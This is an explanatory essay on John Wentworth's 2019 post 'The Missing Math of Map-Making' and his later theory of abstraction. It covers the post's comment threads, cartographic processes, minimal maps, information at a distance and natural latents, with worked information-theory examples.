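# Wentworth's "The Missing Math of Map-Making" and the search for a theory of world-models

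## What the 2019 post asked for

John Wentworth published the short post *The Missing Math of Map-Making* on 28 August 2019 on LessWrong, a forum for writing about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In it he asked for a mathematical theory of the processes that produce accurate maps and accurate beliefs. Wentworth is an independent AI alignment researcher who studies agency through abstraction, as he explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The 2025 update of *The Plan*, his yearly statement of research aims, still starts from confusions about agency and abstraction.

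### Four terms

A territory is the part of the world that somebody wants to represent, and a map is any physical thing or belief that represents it. For example, the streets of a city are a territory, and a printed street plan and a taxi driver's memory of the streets are both maps of it.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits.

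Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. A witness's report of a fair coin flip provides 1 bit of information about the flip if the witness always tells the truth, and none if the witness makes it up.

A causal model is a set of variables with arrows showing which directly affect which, and one can use it to compute the effects of an intervention. For example, low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so the needle's position gives information about storms, but turning the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

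### From the diamond to the street map

Wentworth opens with a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early essays on reasoning, the Sequences, gave LessWrong much of its vocabulary. In *The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007), one of two boxes holds a diamond, and a clever arguer offers to argue for whichever box's owner pays more. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out every sign that favours A.

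Some numbers make the fault plain. Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be in either box, so that an onlooker starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the bids have nothing to do with the contents, the arguer's last line has zero mutual information with the diamond's location, however many true observations stand above it. Yudkowsky contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer, who examines all the signs before writing a conclusion. An inquirer who names the right box four times in five leaves the onlooker with 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so that conclusion is worth 0.28 bits. (The arguer's last line could carry information too, if the owner of the diamond knew about it and bid higher for that reason. The chain from diamond to ink would then run through the bids.)

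Wentworth concludes from this that people should judge a belief by the chain of cause and effect that produced it, a rule he finds throughout the Sequences. People apply the rule when they ask themselves why they believe something, and when they look for biases, which are systematic faults in the process. In some of his examples the chain still exists but starts in the wrong place, as when a number heard by chance pulls an estimate towards it, or when a novel shapes someone's expectations of real events. He adds that processes make accurate maps "to exactly the extent that they approximate Bayesian reasoning", which raises or lowers the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the evidence. He offers no proof, and a few lines later he calls the connection "an intuitive notion", which is a more accurate description.

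Much of the needed theory already existed in 2019. Causal models describe processes, information theory measures how closely a map corresponds to a territory, and Bayesian inference supplies a standard of good reasoning. *The Missing Math of Map-Making* argues that these tools do not yet explain ordinary maps. Wentworth's example is Google making a street map of New York City from photographs taken on its streets. The map leaves out nearly everything in the photographs, including faces, shop signs and the colour of the brick, but it is still accurate in some sense that nobody had defined.

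Mutual information alone cannot supply that sense. If a fixed rule computes the map M from the photographs T, then anyone who has T has no uncertainty about M, so I(M;T) = H(M). The shared information equals the map's entropy, whatever the map shows. A street plan and an archive of brick textures from a single block therefore share the same amount of information with the photographs if their entropies are equal, although only the plan is useful to a driver. Bayesian inference does not help decide what to drop either, since an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the photographs would keep a probability for every arrangement of every brick. A causal model of the printing process would show that the ink depends on the streets, but not that this dependence is the one that matters.

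Beliefs have the same character, as Wentworth points out. People's beliefs are mostly about trees and chairs, and hardly ever about atoms. His request comes to three questions:

1. How should a theory model the information that a map-making process throws away?
2. What does it mean for a map to be accurate at an abstract level?
3. Which properties must a map-making process have in order to produce accurate abstract maps?

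### What the commenters proposed

One commenter thought that algebra already had an answer to the second question, the homomorphism. This is a function from one structure to another that preserves their operations, which for addition means that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). For example, labeling each whole number "even" or "odd" discards almost everything about the number, but odd plus odd still makes even. The commenter's example was a topographic map, which leaves out most of the landscape but preserves relative height, so if the map shows one point as higher than another, the corresponding point in the territory is higher too.

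This idea is precise and covers a good deal, but it leaves gaps. A blank sheet passes the commenter's test because it shows no relations that could be false, so the definition must also require the map to show enough. A map with a single misplaced contour fails. The commenter allowed for such errors by saying the map "approximately" represents the structure, but didn't say how to measure the approximation. And a sheet of random scribbles that happened to match the hills would pass, so the homomorphism definition doesn't answer the third question, about processes.

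Another reader offered an older name for the same idea, "similarity of structure". The phrase comes from Alfred Korzybski, whose book *Science and Sanity* is also the source of "the map is not the territory". Farnam Street, a website on decision-making, reproduces his example that if a correct map shows Dresden between Paris and Warsaw, a similar relation holds between the actual cities. A third commenter said that a map is accurate because an agent can navigate by it.

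In the most useful exchange under *The Missing Math of Map-Making*, a commenter questioned the emphasis on causality and asked why not look only at the intent to summarise, which determines what to throw away, and at the accuracy of the resulting predictions. Wentworth conceded nearly all of this, replying that those two things were "basically the whole story" and that he wanted a theory that could handle both at once. Causality matters mainly for accuracy, because the map-making process determines how good the predictions will be. This reply narrows the request considerably. Theories of prediction and of compression already existed, and a solution would have to join them, using the map-making process to explain why the predictions come true.

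Another commenter suggested borrowing from representation learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems to encode data compactly. Researchers in that field often score an encoding by its reconstruction error, the difference between the original data and what can be rebuilt from the encoding. But some errors matter more than others, depending on who uses the map. The commenter wanted to know which streets a car can use and did not care about roadside billboards, while a friend in advertising might care most about the billboards. They would choose different maps of the same streets, which the commenter took as a challenge to the idea that truth is universal.

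The objection applies only to the choice of questions. Once someone has chosen them, whether a map answers them correctly depends on the map and the streets, so the advertiser can check the driver's map as well as the driver can. The theory still needs the user's interests as an outside input, and Wentworth's later work on natural latents tries to find summaries that depend less on those interests.

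The same commenter went further and argued that people compare a map only with other representations, such as the photographs, and never with reality itself. *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, a separate LessWrong post, similarly argues that the correspondence theory of truth brings in unnecessary metaphysical assumptions. A mathematician can set this problem aside temporarily by writing down a model that contains both territory and map and studying the relation between them from outside, but an agent inside the territory can't step outside it to do the same.

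### The map inside the territory

Wentworth cared about maps mainly because of embedded agents, which are physically part of the world they model. On 26 August 2019, two days before the post, he published a longer essay, *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, and the next day he posted a first formal sketch, *Cartographic Processes*. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2018) had collected the problems that such agents raise for standard theories of rationality, and Wentworth claimed that most of those problems reduce to problems of abstraction.

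Wentworth starts from the fact that a map is too small to include everything in the territory. A sheet of paper has no room for the position of every atom in the streets of New York. Bayesian inference requires even more than one perfect copy, since it assigns a probability to every possible state of the territory. A territory with only 300 independent yes-or-no details has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which exceeds the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent that tried to model its whole world in full would also have to model itself, including that model. Wentworth makes an exception for territories with enough symmetry to have a small, perfect map, such as a wallpaper pattern that can be described by one tile and a rule for repeating it, but he doubts that many real territories are like this.

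The essay uses "abstraction" to mean throwing away information while keeping the ability to make reliable predictions about some aspects of a system. A full description of a gas needs a position and a velocity for each of an enormous number of particles, but the pressure of a simple dilute gas follows from three numbers, P = 2N⟨E⟩/3V, where N is the number of particles, ⟨E⟩ their average kinetic energy and V the volume. Most abstractions are less exact. An engineer treats 0.01 and 0.02 volts alike as a logical zero, and now and then noise in the wires produces a wrong output. Wentworth knew of one field, statistical mechanics, that quantified abstraction without requiring it to be exact, and he thought the physicist E. T. Jaynes had come closest to a general method.

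The essay also has a concept that the post lacks, the query: a question about the territory that a map is meant to answer. To learn how far Times Square is from the Metropolitan Museum, a visitor measures the distance between two symbols on paper and multiplies by the scale. Wentworth lists six problems about maps and queries in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*:

- Given a map-making process, find the queries that its maps answer reliably, for example by watching a cartographer at work.
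- Given the correspondence between map and territory, translate queries from one to the other and back.
- Given a territory, find the kinds of query that a much smaller map can answer. Things with bark and branches usually have leaves, so a compact idea of "tree" predicts a lot about particular trees.
- Given a territory and a class of queries, build the map that discards as much as possible and still answers them.
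- Given a map and the queries it answers, find the territories that it might represent.
- Given several maps that serve different queries, use them together consistently, as a builder must with a street map and a map of the water mains.

Read together with the post, this list gives "accurate at an abstract level" a more definite meaning, which is accurate for a stated class of queries. Wentworth took up the fourth problem first, in the formal work of the following days. A commenter warned that it might take a lot of computation, recalling that in games with imperfect information, finding a nearly optimal abstraction typically takes at least as much computation as solving the full game. The commenter suggested that a theory of maps should therefore probably also require that maps be practical to make. Wentworth welcomed the pointer.

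Wentworth was also asked whether a video camera counts as a map-maker. He answered that the map-maker is the whole chain, from the light source and the objects that reflect the light, through the camera, to whatever machinery finally answers queries. He requires a process that creates the mutual information between map and territory. For example, nobody can draw an accurate street map in an apartment with the blinds down. The camera's recordings could serve as a map in this broad sense, but an agent that plans also needs to work out what would happen if it acted differently. Its map must therefore be a causal model whose hypothetical changes match hypothetical changes in the territory.

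An embedded map can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant raised this difficulty before Wentworth, with the example of a road under construction whose builders look at each map of the final route and then deliberately build a different one. Wentworth's example is Google's traffic map. A troll in the department of transportation could read the forecast and close whichever roads it showed as clear. The forecast can also be wrong without any malice, because a clear road fills up if enough drivers follow the recommendation to take it.

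Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads, each of which takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every hundred cars. If a map forecasts 20 minutes on the first road and 30 on the second, everyone takes the first, which then takes 30 minutes, while the empty second road would take 20. Both forecasts are wrong because people believed them. If the map-maker instead recommends each road to a random half of the drivers, both roads take 25 minutes and a forecast of 25 is correct. No driver gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Wentworth suggests randomised predictions of this kind as a natural remedy. They are a weaker defence against the troll, because if he sees the published forecast before he acts, randomising changes only which road he closes.

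Wentworth admitted that he had not defined what makes a map successful, and he expected a theory of ordinary maps to supply the answer. Demski was less sure. In a comment on *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, he replied that a map is useful partly through its effects on the territory, and that a standard of accuracy that ignores those effects could reward a catastrophic prophecy for fulfilling itself. He also suspected that being uncertain about a fact differs in kind from having to treat something as random because it depends on one's own prediction. Wentworth thought that a still-missing interpretation of probability would cover both. They agreed that the theory would eventually have to address self-reference, but Demski wanted it to constrain the theory from the start because it rules out tempting simplifications. Wentworth went ahead with abstraction, first in the formal posts of that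 August and September and then in a longer series, *Abstraction 2020*.

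## Wentworth's first formal answers, August and September 2019

Wentworth wrote three short formal posts within about ten days of *The Missing Math of Map-Making*, two of them slightly before it, and each addresses part of what he asked for there. On 22 August he gave a test for whether a calculation contains a probabilistic model. *Cartographic Processes*, from 27 August, describes how a map depends on its territory. On 1 September he worked out the smallest map needed to answer a single question.

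### Map and territory in one causal model

*Cartographic Processes* puts a map and its territory inside one larger causal model, in which the territory helps cause the map. Wentworth calls this model a cartographic process. For a street map, it includes the streets, the paper, and all the people, equipment and computations in between. The map matches the territory if someone can translate a class of queries about the territory into queries on the map, and the answers from the map reliably predict the answers from the territory. The territory can be the whole process, including the map, which allows for embedded agents.

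One commenter couldn't tell whether this required a human to intend to make a map. Wentworth answered that he wanted to define, without reference to humans or beliefs, what it means for one physical system to model another.

For a digital thermometer in a room, the territory is the average kinetic energy of the air molecules, and the map is the number on the display. Converting the reading to kelvins and multiplying by 3k/2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, gives the energy. A reading of 20 °C is 293 kelvins, or about 6.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule, counting only the energy of movement from place to place. Heating the room raises the reading, but changing the number on the display has no effect on the air.

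A thermostat reverses the roles of map and territory. Its number is a setting, and a sensor, a control circuit and a heater push the air temperature towards it. If someone turns the setting from 18 to 22 degrees, the air warms to 22. If they then open a window, the setting stays at 22 and the heater runs harder. So the setting is the territory and the air is its map, and a person who can't see the dial can work out the setting by measuring the air. Wentworth generalizes this to say that any control process is a cartographic process, with its target as the territory and the environment it controls as the map.

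The principle holds only as far as the controller works. On a cold night, a weak heater may leave the air at 17 degrees when the dial is set to 22, and then the air is a bad map of the dial. The definition is also broad, since few people would call warm air a map of a dial. That breadth suits embedded agents, who both learn about the world and act on it, but it also means the definition does not distinguish describing something from controlling it.

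Planning requires a causal map, so Wentworth next considers the case where map and territory are both causal models. In the simplest correspondence, which he calls coarse-graining, the map merges many variables into one. This works for a set of variables whose causes mostly don't overlap with their effects. The molecules in a room get their energy from mostly the same places, the walls and one another, so a modeller can merge them into a gas with a temperature and study what changes the temperature.

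Coarse-graining doesn't explain the thermostat. A good simple model of it has a single arrow from the setting to the energy of the air. In the physical system, the air, sensor and heater influence one another, though always forward in time. The controller makes the system behave as if the single arrow were there.

Wentworth conjectures from these two cases that whenever interventions on a map correspond to interventions on a territory, and the territory's causal structure implies the map's, the correspondence is some combination of coarse-graining and embedded cartographic processes. He expected the idea of a correspondence to be straightforward to formalise, but he put that work off and relied on intuition.

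His evidence was a handful of examples. In another discussion he considered a circuit in which a knob sets the current I through a resistor R, so that the voltage is V = IR. With the current at 2 amperes, raising the resistance from 5 to 10 ohms raises the voltage from 10 to 20 volts. But if someone keeps adjusting the knob to hold the voltage at 10 volts, the current falls to 1 ampere, as if voltage and resistance together caused the current. This apparent reversal of cause and effect depends on the person at the knob, who acts as a controller. Every such mismatch Wentworth had seen involved either feedback control or an embedded model of the system, though he called the generalisation very speculative.

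Some of the formal work that he put off already existed. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, defined when two causal models of the same system agree about interventions. One function, τ, turns each detailed state into a coarse state. Another, ω, turns each allowed intervention i on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. The coarse model is an "exact transformation" of the detailed one if, for every allowed i, carrying out i in the detailed model and then summarising the result with τ gives the same probabilities as carrying out ω(i) in the coarse model. Every coarse intervention must also have at least one detailed counterpart, and if one detailed intervention extends another, its coarse counterpart must extend the other's.

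Total cholesterol fails this test as a cause of heart disease because it is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which affect the disease in opposite directions. If one diet raises LDL by 20 units and another raises HDL by 20 units, a model that contains only the total must predict the same effect for both diets, and it will be wrong about at least one. Rubenstein and colleagues trace the conflicting results of old dietary experiments to the mistake of treating total cholesterol as a cause.

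Their definition provides a test for any proposed map, but not a list of all the ways to pass it, which is what Wentworth's conjecture is about. One of their examples suggests that the conjecture will be hard to settle. A chemist can model a reaction by the final ratios of reactants and products, ignoring how the mixture got there. In a reversible reaction, molecules react in both directions as the mixture settles, so influence runs back and forth much as it does around a thermostat, but the flask contains no controller. Wentworth had not given the definitions needed to decide whether this is coarse-graining over time, a cartographic process or a counterexample.

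### Finding a model inside a calculation

A system can also contain a map that isn't recognizable as one. A living cell or a neural network takes in data and produces outputs, and there are general arguments that evolution or training should push it towards something like Bayesian reasoning about its surroundings. Wentworth wanted a way to check whether such a system does reason like that, and with which model. In the post of 22 August he solves a small version of the problem, for the Naive Bayes model, in which one hidden state affects several readings that are independent of one another once the hidden state is known.

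His example is a seismologist who knows no statistics and has a set of unreliable earthquake sensors. She gives each sensor one score for when it goes off and another for when it stays silent, guided by her sense of how reliable it is. Then she adds up the scores. This procedure is equivalent to Naive Bayes, because the logarithm of the odds of an earthquake is also a sum:

ln(P[θ|x] / P[not θ|x]) = ln(P[θ] / P[not θ]) + Σᵢ ln(P[xᵢ|θ] / P[xᵢ|not θ])

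Here θ is the hypothesis that there is an earthquake and xᵢ is the reading of sensor i. The first term on the right is the prior log odds, before any readings, and each later term is the evidence from one sensor.

Suppose sensor A goes off in 80% of earthquakes and 10% of quiet periods, and sensor B in 60% and 20%. Then A's correct score when it goes off is ln 8, about 2.08, and B's is ln 3, about 1.10. If the odds of an earthquake start at 1 to 99 and both sensors go off, the odds rise to 24 to 99, a probability of about 20%. The seismologist's own scores may be far from these, but they still match some Naive Bayes model, perhaps a badly mistaken one. Wentworth treats whether the model is correct as a separate question.

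To generalise, let f(x) be whatever the system computes from its inputs x. The system contains a Naive Bayes model if somebody can decode f(x) into log odds that have the right form. For each possible hidden state θ, this requires functions G and gᵢ and a constant c such that, for every possible input x,

G(f(x)) = c + Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ)

G decodes the output, c is the prior log odds and gᵢ is the evidence from input i. For the seismologist, G leaves the total unchanged, c is zero and the gᵢ are her scores. (If there are three or more hidden states, the log odds should compare two states at a time. Readings that are independent given each state separately need not be independent given "not θ", which lumps several states together.)

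The test has some force, as the exclusive-or of two bits shows. Its output is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ, so the equation has to hold in four cases:

- G(0) = c + g₁(0) + g₂(0)
- G(0) = c + g₁(1) + g₂(1)
- G(1) = c + g₁(0) + g₂(1)
- G(1) = c + g₁(1) + g₂(0)

The right-hand sides of the first two lines have the same sum as those of the last two, so 2G(0) = 2G(1), and G is constant. Comparing the first line with the third then gives g₂(0) = g₂(1), and comparing the first with the fourth gives g₁(0) = g₁(1). Every solution is constant and so describes a model in which neither bit is evidence of anything. That makes sense, because one bit alone gives no information about whether the two are equal.

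A commenter noticed that constant functions always satisfy the equation. If G equals c and every gᵢ is zero, it holds for any f, so the test as Wentworth stated it never fails. Wentworth agreed that he had left out some assumptions, because he was "not yet convinced" which ones were right. The mathematician János Aczél, whose work on such equations Wentworth was using, assumes that G and the gᵢ are monotonic, meaning that they never change direction. Requiring them to strictly rise or fall excludes constants, but Wentworth thought that people usually chose the monotonicity assumption for convenience. It also excludes reasonable models, such as a test for good health in which the evidence from a patient's temperature should peak near 37 °C and fall on both sides.

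Non-constant solutions are also ambiguous. If we double all of the seismologist's scores and have G double the total, the equation still holds, but the model draws much more confident conclusions from the same readings. If we multiply by minus one instead, a high total becomes evidence against θ. The equation therefore doesn't determine how confident the system is, or even whether a high total means "earthquake" or "no earthquake". Wentworth said in a later comment that there is "a completely unambiguous sense" in which some systems implement certain probabilistic models and others do not. With a suitable ban on constants, that may be true of whether a system contains any Naive Bayes model, but which model it contains and what that model is about remain ambiguous unless one also looks at how the system uses its output.

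Another commenter objected to the word "embedded", because the set-up clearly separates the system from its inputs. Wentworth replied that one could apply the test to any piece of a larger computation, without deciding in advance where an agent ends and its environment begins. Other researchers have since developed more general accounts of physical systems as Bayesian reasoners.

### The smallest map for one question

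Wentworth's post of 1 September is about what a map should discard. He starts with the simplest case, a single yes-or-no query q, such as whether Times Square is more than a mile from the Metropolitan Museum. Given data X, such as a database of street photographs, he wants a minimal map, meaning a summary of X that keeps all of its information about q and as little else as possible. He proves that the probability P[q|X] is a minimal map; any other minimal map is a recoding of it.

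The first step is to show that P[q|X] loses nothing relevant. Suppose someone spends a night calculating from a huge pile of data that q has a probability of 0.7, and by morning the computer has died and the data are gone. Knowing only the result, what probability should they give to q? It should still be 0.7, because q has a probability of 0.7 under each of the data sets that would have led to that result, and so also on average over them. The remaining uncertainty about q is therefore the same whether one knows X or only P[q|X]:

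H(q | P[q|X]) = H(q | X), and so I(q; P[q|X]) = I(q; X)

The same holds if the computer dies partway through, provided that enough intermediate results survive to finish the calculation.

To show that the summary is also minimal, let f(X) be any other summary that keeps all the information about q. X determines f(X), so the information in X about q splits into two parts:

I(q; X) = I(q; f(X)) + I(q; X | f(X))

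The last term is what X adds for someone who already knows f(X), and it can't be negative. Hence I(q; f(X)) ≤ I(q; X), which is the data processing inequality: no calculation on the data can create new information about q. If f(X) loses nothing, the two sides are equal and the last term is zero, which means that q and X are independent once f(X) is known. It follows that

P[q | X] = P[q | X, f(X)] = P[q | f(X)]

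Anyone who has f(X) can therefore compute P[q|X]. Every lossless summary determines this probability, so none can have lower entropy than the probability itself. "Lossless" means only that the summary keeps all the information X contains about q, which may not be much.

Suppose X has four equally likely values, for which q has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. X has 2 bits of entropy, but P[q|X] has only 1 bit because it takes two values, each half the time. Before X is observed, q has a probability of 0.55 and an entropy of about 0.993 bits. Afterwards, the remaining entropy is 0.469 bits if the probability is 0.9 and 0.722 bits if it is 0.2, an average of 0.595. X and its one-bit summary, P[q|X], therefore each provide about 0.397 bits of information about q.

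A different one-bit summary could record whether X is in an odd or an even position. It has the same entropy and shares just as much information with X, but it is useless for this query because q has a probability of 0.55 either way. Once somebody specifies the query, the mathematics can distinguish a street plan from an archive of brick textures, which mutual information with the photographs couldn't do.

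The theorem was not new. In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) had grouped all inputs that give the same probabilities for an output, which can have more than two values. They stated that this grouping predicts the output as well as any other grouping and has the lowest entropy of those that do. They found essentially the same construction in the philosopher Wesley Salmon's work on explanation, which goes back to 1971, although it seems nobody had proved there that it was optimal.

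Shalizi and Crutchfield also compare it with the information bottleneck, a method by Tishby, Pereira and Bialek that permits some loss. The method minimises I(M;X) − β I(M;q), where M is the map and β is the weight given to a bit of prediction relative to a bit of storage. In the example above, the one-bit map beats a blank sheet only if β is above about 2.5. But someone has to choose β, and Shalizi and Crutchfield call any particular choice *ad hoc*.

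Wentworth mainly adds an interpretation, in which a probability is itself a map. He later used the result, under the name Minimal Map Theorem, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* to show when an optimal controller must contain a model. In 2019 he saw the next step as sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep all the information a sample contains about the process that produced it. For example, estimating a coin's unknown bias from 100 flips requires only the number of heads, so 101 possible counts replace 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. He also wanted approximate versions for cases where no smaller lossless map exists. Someone must still choose the queries, a problem he worked on for years afterwards.

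In a follow-up, Wentworth asked how to forget one particular thing and keep the rest. Someone flips two coins and wants to discard everything about their sum, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The flips contain 2 bits and the sum 1.5, so half a bit should be left over. Keeping that half bit requires a random rule. One that works records which coin came up heads if exactly one did, and otherwise names a coin at random. The record is equally likely to name either coin whatever the sum is, and it carries half a bit about the flips. Wentworth hoped this would connect ordinary uncertainty with the deliberate randomness of game theory, which had come up in his discussion of traffic maps. Commenters soon showed that the leftover information can't always be saved if the thing to forget depends on more than the data.

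Wentworth had claimed that his reading of probability makes sense without endlessly repeated experiments or agents who hold beliefs. A commenter objected that P[q|X] includes the prior probability of q, which never came from X. In the four-value example, changing the prior from 0.55 to 0.2 while keeping the evidence the same changes the map's two values from 0.9 and 0.2 to about 0.65 and 0.05. The commenter compared a prior to the origin of a coordinate system, which is arbitrary but hard to do without.

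Wentworth conceded the point and said he had never meant to get rid of priors. The commenter then asked what a prior could be if there are no agents with beliefs. One suggested answer was frequencies, but these are part of the machinery Wentworth had hoped to avoid. He was no longer sure whether he stood by his original claim when pressed on it.

The objection weakens the interpretation more than the theorem. Changing the prior alters the two numbers but not the grouping, since the first two values of X still go together and so do the last two. The exception is a prior of exactly 0 or 1, which no evidence can change. The grouping does depend on how likely each value of X is if q is true and if it is false, so those likelihoods still need a source.

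Wentworth acknowledged that he had dealt with only half of map-making, the processing of data. The other half is collection, the process that produces X and connects it to the territory. If X is the clever arguer's page, a reader who assumes the listed signs are a fair sample will calculate a high probability that the diamond is in box B. That probability is a perfect minimal map of the page under the reader's assumptions, but it does not help find the diamond. *Cartographic Processes* includes the physical chain from territory to data but does not measure how much information the chain transmits. Wentworth also doubted that collection and processing would always separate cleanly in real map-makers. A camera car that consults the half-finished map to choose its next street is doing both at once.

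## From chosen queries to natural latents, 2019 to 2026

The minimal map theorem starts from a query that somebody has already chosen. In December 2019 Wentworth extended it to whole classes of queries, in *What is Abstraction?* (2019), and noticed that the extended version was far too easy to satisfy. Let D be a detailed model of the territory, M a map and Q a class of queries. M is a good abstraction of D if it gives every query the same probability as D does:

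P[q | M] = P[q | D] for every q in Q

One of Wentworth's examples of a map is the sentence "I am going to play tennis". A friend who hears it can predict a good deal about the next hour without knowing the racket, the opponent or the position of any molecule. The questions it helps to answer are hard to list in advance. Wentworth called it cheating to define Q as all the questions whose probabilities change when the friend hears the sentence, because anything would then count as a map of anything. For example, an archive of brick textures from one block would be a perfect map of New York if Q contained only questions about those bricks.

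Wentworth's first remedy was to look for natural abstractions, which are large sets of queries that all require roughly the same information. For example, the few numbers needed to find the pressure of a gas are also enough to answer almost any other question about its later large-scale behaviour. A commenter doubted that usefulness could be separated from goals, since two friends who want as many DNA strings as possible to have a prime MD5 hash (a number computed by scrambling the string) need a concept for such strings that nobody else needs. Wentworth agreed that what to keep depends on what one wants, but he thought this mattered less than it seems because some information serves far more goals than other information. Writing DNA as a sequence of four letters, for instance, is useful to nearly everyone who studies it. He could have given the same answer about the driver and the advertiser,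 but he could still find these large sets only by checking queries one by one.

### Information at a distance

Wentworth found a more practical rule a few months later. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020) he proposed keeping whatever is relevant to things far away and throwing out the rest. Suppose that the variables X affect distant variables Y only through the variables Z in between. If Z is noisy, most of the detail in X never reaches Y. A summary f(X) is then good enough if

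P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)] for every Y that is far from X

Nobody has to list queries any more, since Q is now everything one might ask about distant variables.

When someone types "4+3" into a computer, X is the set of voltages in the part of the chip that does the addition, Z is the surrounding circuitry and Y is the picture on the screen. Each transistor responds to whether its input counts as a 0 or a 1, then outputs a new voltage with its own noise. A few microns away, the exact voltages in X no longer matter, and f(X) is just the number 7. Similarly, an astronomer predicting the sun's path replaces each distant star with its total mass and centre of mass.

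An agent that makes plans needs a stronger condition, namely that any two interventions with the same summary have the same distant effects. For example, a driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can choose any route out of the Bay Area that reaches the right highway by noon, because the choice doesn't affect the streets in Los Angeles.

To apply the rule, somebody still has to decide which variables are near. Wentworth left this to the application, which might use positions in space, moments in time or steps in a causal model. Distance can also be a misleading guide to which details matter. One reader gave the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses rows of computer memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Electrical details that programmers normally ignore then have consequences far from the chip, so f(X) has to include them.

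Wentworth's Telephone Theorem describes what information survives when a message passes through a long chain (M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …). The information that Mₙ carries about M₀ can never increase, so it eventually levels off, and whatever remains must pass through the later steps almost perfectly. In the limit, only deterministic constraints between neighbouring messages, of the form fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁), can carry this information. In a closed box of gas, these constraints are the conservation of energy, volume and the number of molecules.

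If each person in a line passes on a single bit and gets it wrong 1% of the time, the second person has 0.92 bits of information about the original, but after 100 steps only about 0.013 bits remain. One reader found the mathematics close to tautological, since a quantity that can't rise or go below zero must approach a limit. The theorem still helps show where to look for abstractions, but it doesn't specify how much information survives over a given finite distance.

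Information that survives in this way usually exists in many places. Wentworth built on this in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, using the example of a turning gear. Any chunk of its metal is enough to work out how far the whole gear has turned. Given that rotation, the small vibrations of widely separated chunks are independent.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell turned these two properties of the gear into definitions. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they ask when one agent's concepts are certain to be expressible in another's. In practice people do understand each other, and babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they hadn't already narrowed down what a word might mean. But the philosopher W. V. O. Quine had made such translation look hopeless by arguing that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions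 with completely different internal structures.

Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents who each have a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two well-separated portions of a gas. Each also uses a latent variable, meaning one that they do not observe directly but use to explain what they observe. Alice's latent is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions:

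- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability. They may disagree about anything else.
- **Mediation.** Each latent accounts for everything the observables have in common, so that P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] P[X₂ | Λ].

A latent is natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Redundancy means that either observable alone determines the latent: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). In the approximate version, H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) must both be small.

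The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly satisfies both conditions. Either portion gives a very precise estimate of it, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one portion provides almost no information about the other, because chaotic collisions have wiped out any other connection. Either condition alone is easy to meet, since the complete state of the first portion is a mediator and a constant is redundant.

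The central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Let Λ be any mediator and Λ′ any redundant variable. Once Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and therefore so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But these two are always equal, since both are Λ′, and a variable can only be independent of itself if it never varies. So fixing Λ also fixes Λ′:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(f₁(X₁); f₂(X₂) | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0

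A natural latent is therefore both the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each can compute the other's. In the terms of the 2019 post, a natural latent is a minimal map of X₁ for predicting X₂ and of X₂ for predicting X₁. The queries come from the territory, since the map of each part is used to predict the other.

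Wentworth and Lorell then prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" half is the central theorem. For the "only if" half, they note that Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of each variable, which is the redundancy condition.

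This second half depends on allowing Bob's latents to be very odd. For example, Bob could use the position of every molecule in one portion of gas as his "concept", which doesn't summarise anything. If Alice knew that Bob's latents were compact, she might be able to guarantee translation with a latent that isn't natural. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this by limiting the result to cases without further constraints.

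They work through one example numerically. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, in effect the side that came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The first median is nearly redundant, because someone who sees only the second batch can usually guess it. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. Nearly all of it comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up 6% of the possibilities and leave roughly one bit of uncertainty each.

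In general, the redundant variable's entropy given the mediator is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For Carol this bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, and tracking the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. So someone who knows the coin's bias almost always knows her median.

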